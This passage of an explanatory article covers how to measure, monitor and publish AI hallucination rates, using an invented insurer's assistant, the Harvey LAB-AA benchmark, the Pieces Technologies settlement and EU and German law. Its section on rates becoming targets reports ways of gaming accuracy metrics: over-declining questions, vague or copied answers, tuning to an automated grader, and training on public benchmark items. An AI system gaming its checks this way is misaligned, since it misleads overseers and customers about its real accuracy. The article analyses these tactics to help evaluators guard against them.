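The current version then scores 950 + 50*w* and the update 400 + 100*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 11, so the update is better only if a serious error is less than 11 times as bad as an ordinary one. Few managers could defend a particular weight. A weighted total also lets a large drop in ordinary errors make up for a rise in serious ones. With a weight of 5, the update has the lower (better) score, 900 against 1,200, even though it makes twice as many serious errors.

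The insurer could avoid this by setting separate limits, such as at most 2% of answers wrong and at most 0.1% seriously wrong. The update would meet the first limit but fail the second.

A release should pass only if the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the measured rate, is below the limit. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.1% of answers are seriously wrong takes about 3,000 answers without a serious error. If checking that many for every release is too expensive, the insurer can draw up a list of 200 questions about emergencies and deadlines, and block a release if the assistant gets any of them seriously wrong. It has to fix the list's length in advance, because a longer list makes the rule stricter. An assistant that makes a serious error on 0.1% of such questions would fail a list of 200 about 18% of the time and a list of 3,000 about 95% of the time.

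### When one error voids the work

Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in its legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, where one material hallucination voids a piece of work. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor errors do not affect the score. The benchmark is based on one from Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms. An AI system receives a client's documents and has to produce work that a senior lawyer could review, and graders mark it against an expert's checklist. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, version 1.1 added the rule because Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affected which work lawyers preferred.

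For the remaining tasks, three language models grade the work against a checklist. The score is the average share of the three that mark every item as met.

| System | Checklist items met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Medium) | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% |

Of the top 15 systems on the leaderboard, Muse Spark meets the most checklist items, but its hallucinations reduce its score to less than half the leader's. GPT-6.2 Astra at its medium setting rarely hallucinates but scores slightly lower than Muse Spark because it misses more items. A buyer who saw only the final scores would think these two systems had much the same problem.

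The leader's low score comes mostly from unmet checklist items. Its rate of 0.03 hallucinations per task amounts to three or four in 120 tasks, so they can void only about 3% of its work. Artificial Analysis also publishes a more lenient score that allows one or two missed items but still no material hallucinations, which may suit a firm whose lawyers are willing to fill small gaps.

Because the graders decide which errors are material, changing the graders can change the scores. Version 1.1 also has new tasks, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores from this version with those from version 1.0. Vals AI, another testing company, runs the benchmark with Harvey's own tools and warns against comparing its results with those from Artificial Analysis.

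### Monitoring the live product

After release, customers ask about new things, the insurer changes its policies, and the supplier may update the model. The insurer can monitor the effects by checking a random sample of live answers and re-running a fixed set of questions.

Suppose a claims handler checks 400 random answers from an assistant each month and finds 12 wrong in October (3%) and 16 in November (4%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +3.5 percentage points, so the assistant may not have changed. If the true rate had risen from 3% to 4%, two samples of this size would show a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time, and about one time in five the November sample would contain fewer errors than the October one.

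For an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers to check each month is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For 3% and 4%, this gives a sample size of about 5,300. A sample of 400 can still catch large changes. If the insurer investigates whenever it finds at least 20 errors, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of months while the true rate is 3%, and it will notice a rise to 6% in about five months out of six.

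Serious errors are too rare for this method. Distinguishing 50 serious errors a month from 100 would require checking about 23,500 answers a month, nearly half of the total. If there were 50 a month, a sample of 400 answers would contain none about two-thirds of the time. The insurer should also look where serious errors are likely, for example by checking all 1,000 or so monthly answers about medical emergencies and every complaint that mentions the assistant. These checks find errors to fix, but they do not give a rate for all answers because the answers checked are not a random sample.

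The insurer re-runs the fixed set whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the documents, to measure the effect of that change. It first updates any reference answers that the new documents affect. Suppose the set has 500 questions, and wrong answers rise from 15 to 25 after an update. If those results came from two separate samples of questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the questions are the same, so the insurer can see that 14 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

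Developers will gradually correct the errors found with a fixed set of questions, so the set becomes easier than real traffic. The insurer can replace some of the questions from time to time and run both the old and new sets once to see how much of any change in the rate comes from the new questions.

The grader's model version and instructions must also stay fixed. Suppose the insurer's grader has a sensitivity of 0.80, and an update lowers its specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. If 4% of answers are truly wrong, the flagged rate would rise from 8% to 9.9%, even though the assistant had not changed. If the supplier withdraws the old grader, the insurer can have both versions grade the same stored answers before it switches.

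### When the rate becomes a target

Once a manager has promised a rate, developers have a reason to reach it in the cheapest way, which may not help customers.

The easiest way to lower the hallucination rate is to have the assistant decline more questions. Suppose it stops answering the 5,000 questions a month where its confidence is lowest, and these include half of its 1,000 wrong answers. The rate falls from 2% to 1.1% of answers given, but customers also lose 4,500 right answers. The insurer should therefore also limit how often the assistant declines questions that its documents can answer.

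Developers can also make the answers vaguer. The insurer can prevent this by setting a minimum for completeness, the share of required facts that appear in the answer.

If the target is faithfulness, the assistant can meet it by copying whole passages from the policy. The grader will pass them, and they may contain every required fact, but the customer has to find the answer in a page of legal language. The insurer can limit the length of answers and measure how much of each one is copied text. A better check is to give some answers to people who do not know the policy and ask them what the customer should do next.

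Tuning to the grader is harder to notice because it can happen unintentionally. Suppose a developer tries 20 sets of instructions that are all equally good, testing each on a different random sample of 400 answers. If the grader flags 8% of answers on average, the lowest rate among the 20 will typically be about 5.5%, just by luck. The developer may also pick instructions that produce errors the grader tends to miss. The insurer should test the chosen version again on questions the developer has not seen, and have people grade the answers.

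Benchmarks can use private questions in the same way. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience v1.1, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The scores were almost perfectly correlated, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Developers had little time to train on the new public questions before this comparison, so it is most useful as a baseline. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on them.

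### Pieces Technologies

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies over a hallucination rate the company had published. Pieces, which is based in Dallas, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. According to Healthcare Dive, it had advertised a rate of less than 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and an equivalent rate, less than one in 100,000, for "severe" ones.

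The Texas Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024) alleges that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to the product. The press release does not give the rate that investigators thought was correct, and the Attorney General's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated. The settlement therefore does not prove that the advertised rate was wrong or show by how much.

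The parties filed the agreement, an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in court in late August, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). It imposes no fine and lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. If the company advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, adds that an independent auditor can substantiate the figures instead. Pieces must also give customers documents that explain the product's purpose, known risks and limitations. Under the Texas statute (Public.Law, *Section 17.58*), breaking such an agreement is prima facie evidence of a violation, enough to prove one unless the company can rebut it.

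Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it said the press release misrepresented the agreement, which does not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries. Without one, it is more important for the company to publish its own definition of "severe".

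A severe error rate below one in 100,000 is very hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, a doctor would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

Pieces used software to reduce this work. The company told Healthcare Dive that its system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews those. Severe errors that the second AI misses are therefore never counted. The company needs about 375,000 summaries without a confirmed severe error if the second AI catches 80% of them, and 600,000 if it catches half. Pieces could measure how many it catches by inserting severe errors into some summaries and checking whether the AI flags them.

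The advertised rate of "<1 per 100,000" also lacks a unit. If the unit is statements, and a summary contains 60 of them, as in the study of a seven-hospital system, about one summary in 1,700 could contain a severe error.

### Legal duties on accuracy

Texas relied on a general law against deceptive trade practices, whereas the European Union's AI Act has a specific rule for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and perform consistently, and their instructions for use to state their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act's explanatory introduction urges providers to present this information without "misunderstandings or misleading statements" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

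The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan among high-risk uses. The invented insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, because it answers questions and does not decide who gets cover.

Article 15 does not apply yet. After this year's amendments, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline last updated in October 2026).

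Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not prescribe a metric. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until more detailed rules are published, two providers could use different denominators to calculate the accuracy they declare. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, recommends accuracy thresholds suited to the system's purpose, documented test results and an alert when performance drops.

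In the United States, NIST's voluntary 2024 profile for generative AI recommends setting minimum performance thresholds for release decisions and checking sources and citations both before release and during monitoring. It also advises against drawing broad conclusions about performance from narrow or anecdotal tests.

Companies can already be liable for individual false statements, whatever accuracy they declare. In the Munich case against Google (LG München I, 2026), the court's judgment of 28 May imposed an interim injunction against most of the statements that the two publishers had complained about, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It treated AI Overviews as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for search engines and hosting services.

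The court also found that Google "is certainly capable of verifying the content of the AI Overview" against its sources, in PPC Land's translation, which would be a test of faithfulness. According to the publishers, a search eight days after their first complaint still produced similar text. An injunction against particular false statements applies even if nearly all of a product's other answers are right, so an operator needs a quick way to correct reported errors as well as a low average rate.

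Google said it would appeal the ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). But *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes similar decisions by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, under different laws. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could settle the question.

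### What a published rate must state

Other people can check a rate only if the company publishes:

- what counts as an error, and whether graders compared answers with the facts or with the retrieved text;
- the number of errors and the number they are divided by, with the unit (questions, answers or claims);
- the number of abstentions, and how they affect the rate;
- the number of errors in each severity class, with definitions;
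- where the questions came from, how the company selected them and when it ran the test;
- the versions of the product, model and documents, and how many times the product answered each question;
- who or what graded the answers, how often the grader agrees with people, and whether the rate is corrected for its mistakes;
- the confidence interval;
- who ran the test and whether an outsider can repeat it or inspect the graded answers.

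The last item can be difficult when the answers contain private information, as hospital summaries do. In that case, an independent auditor can inspect the answers, as the Texas settlement allows.

The invented insurer could fit all of this into a short statement:

> In November 2026 we drew 400 customer questions at random from that month's logs. Version 7 of our assistant, using the model and policy documents listed below, received each question once, answered 380 and declined 20. Two claims handlers compared every answer with the rules in force and settled their disagreements by discussion. We used no automatic grader and made no correction. We counted an answer as wrong if it contained any false statement. Twelve were wrong, or 3.2% of answers given (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 5.4%). One of the 12 was serious, meaning it could have cost the customer a payout or endangered their health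 (0.3% of answers given, interval 0.05% to 1.5%). Two were moderate and nine were minor, as defined below. We ran the test ourselves, and an independent auditor can inspect the questions and graded answers.
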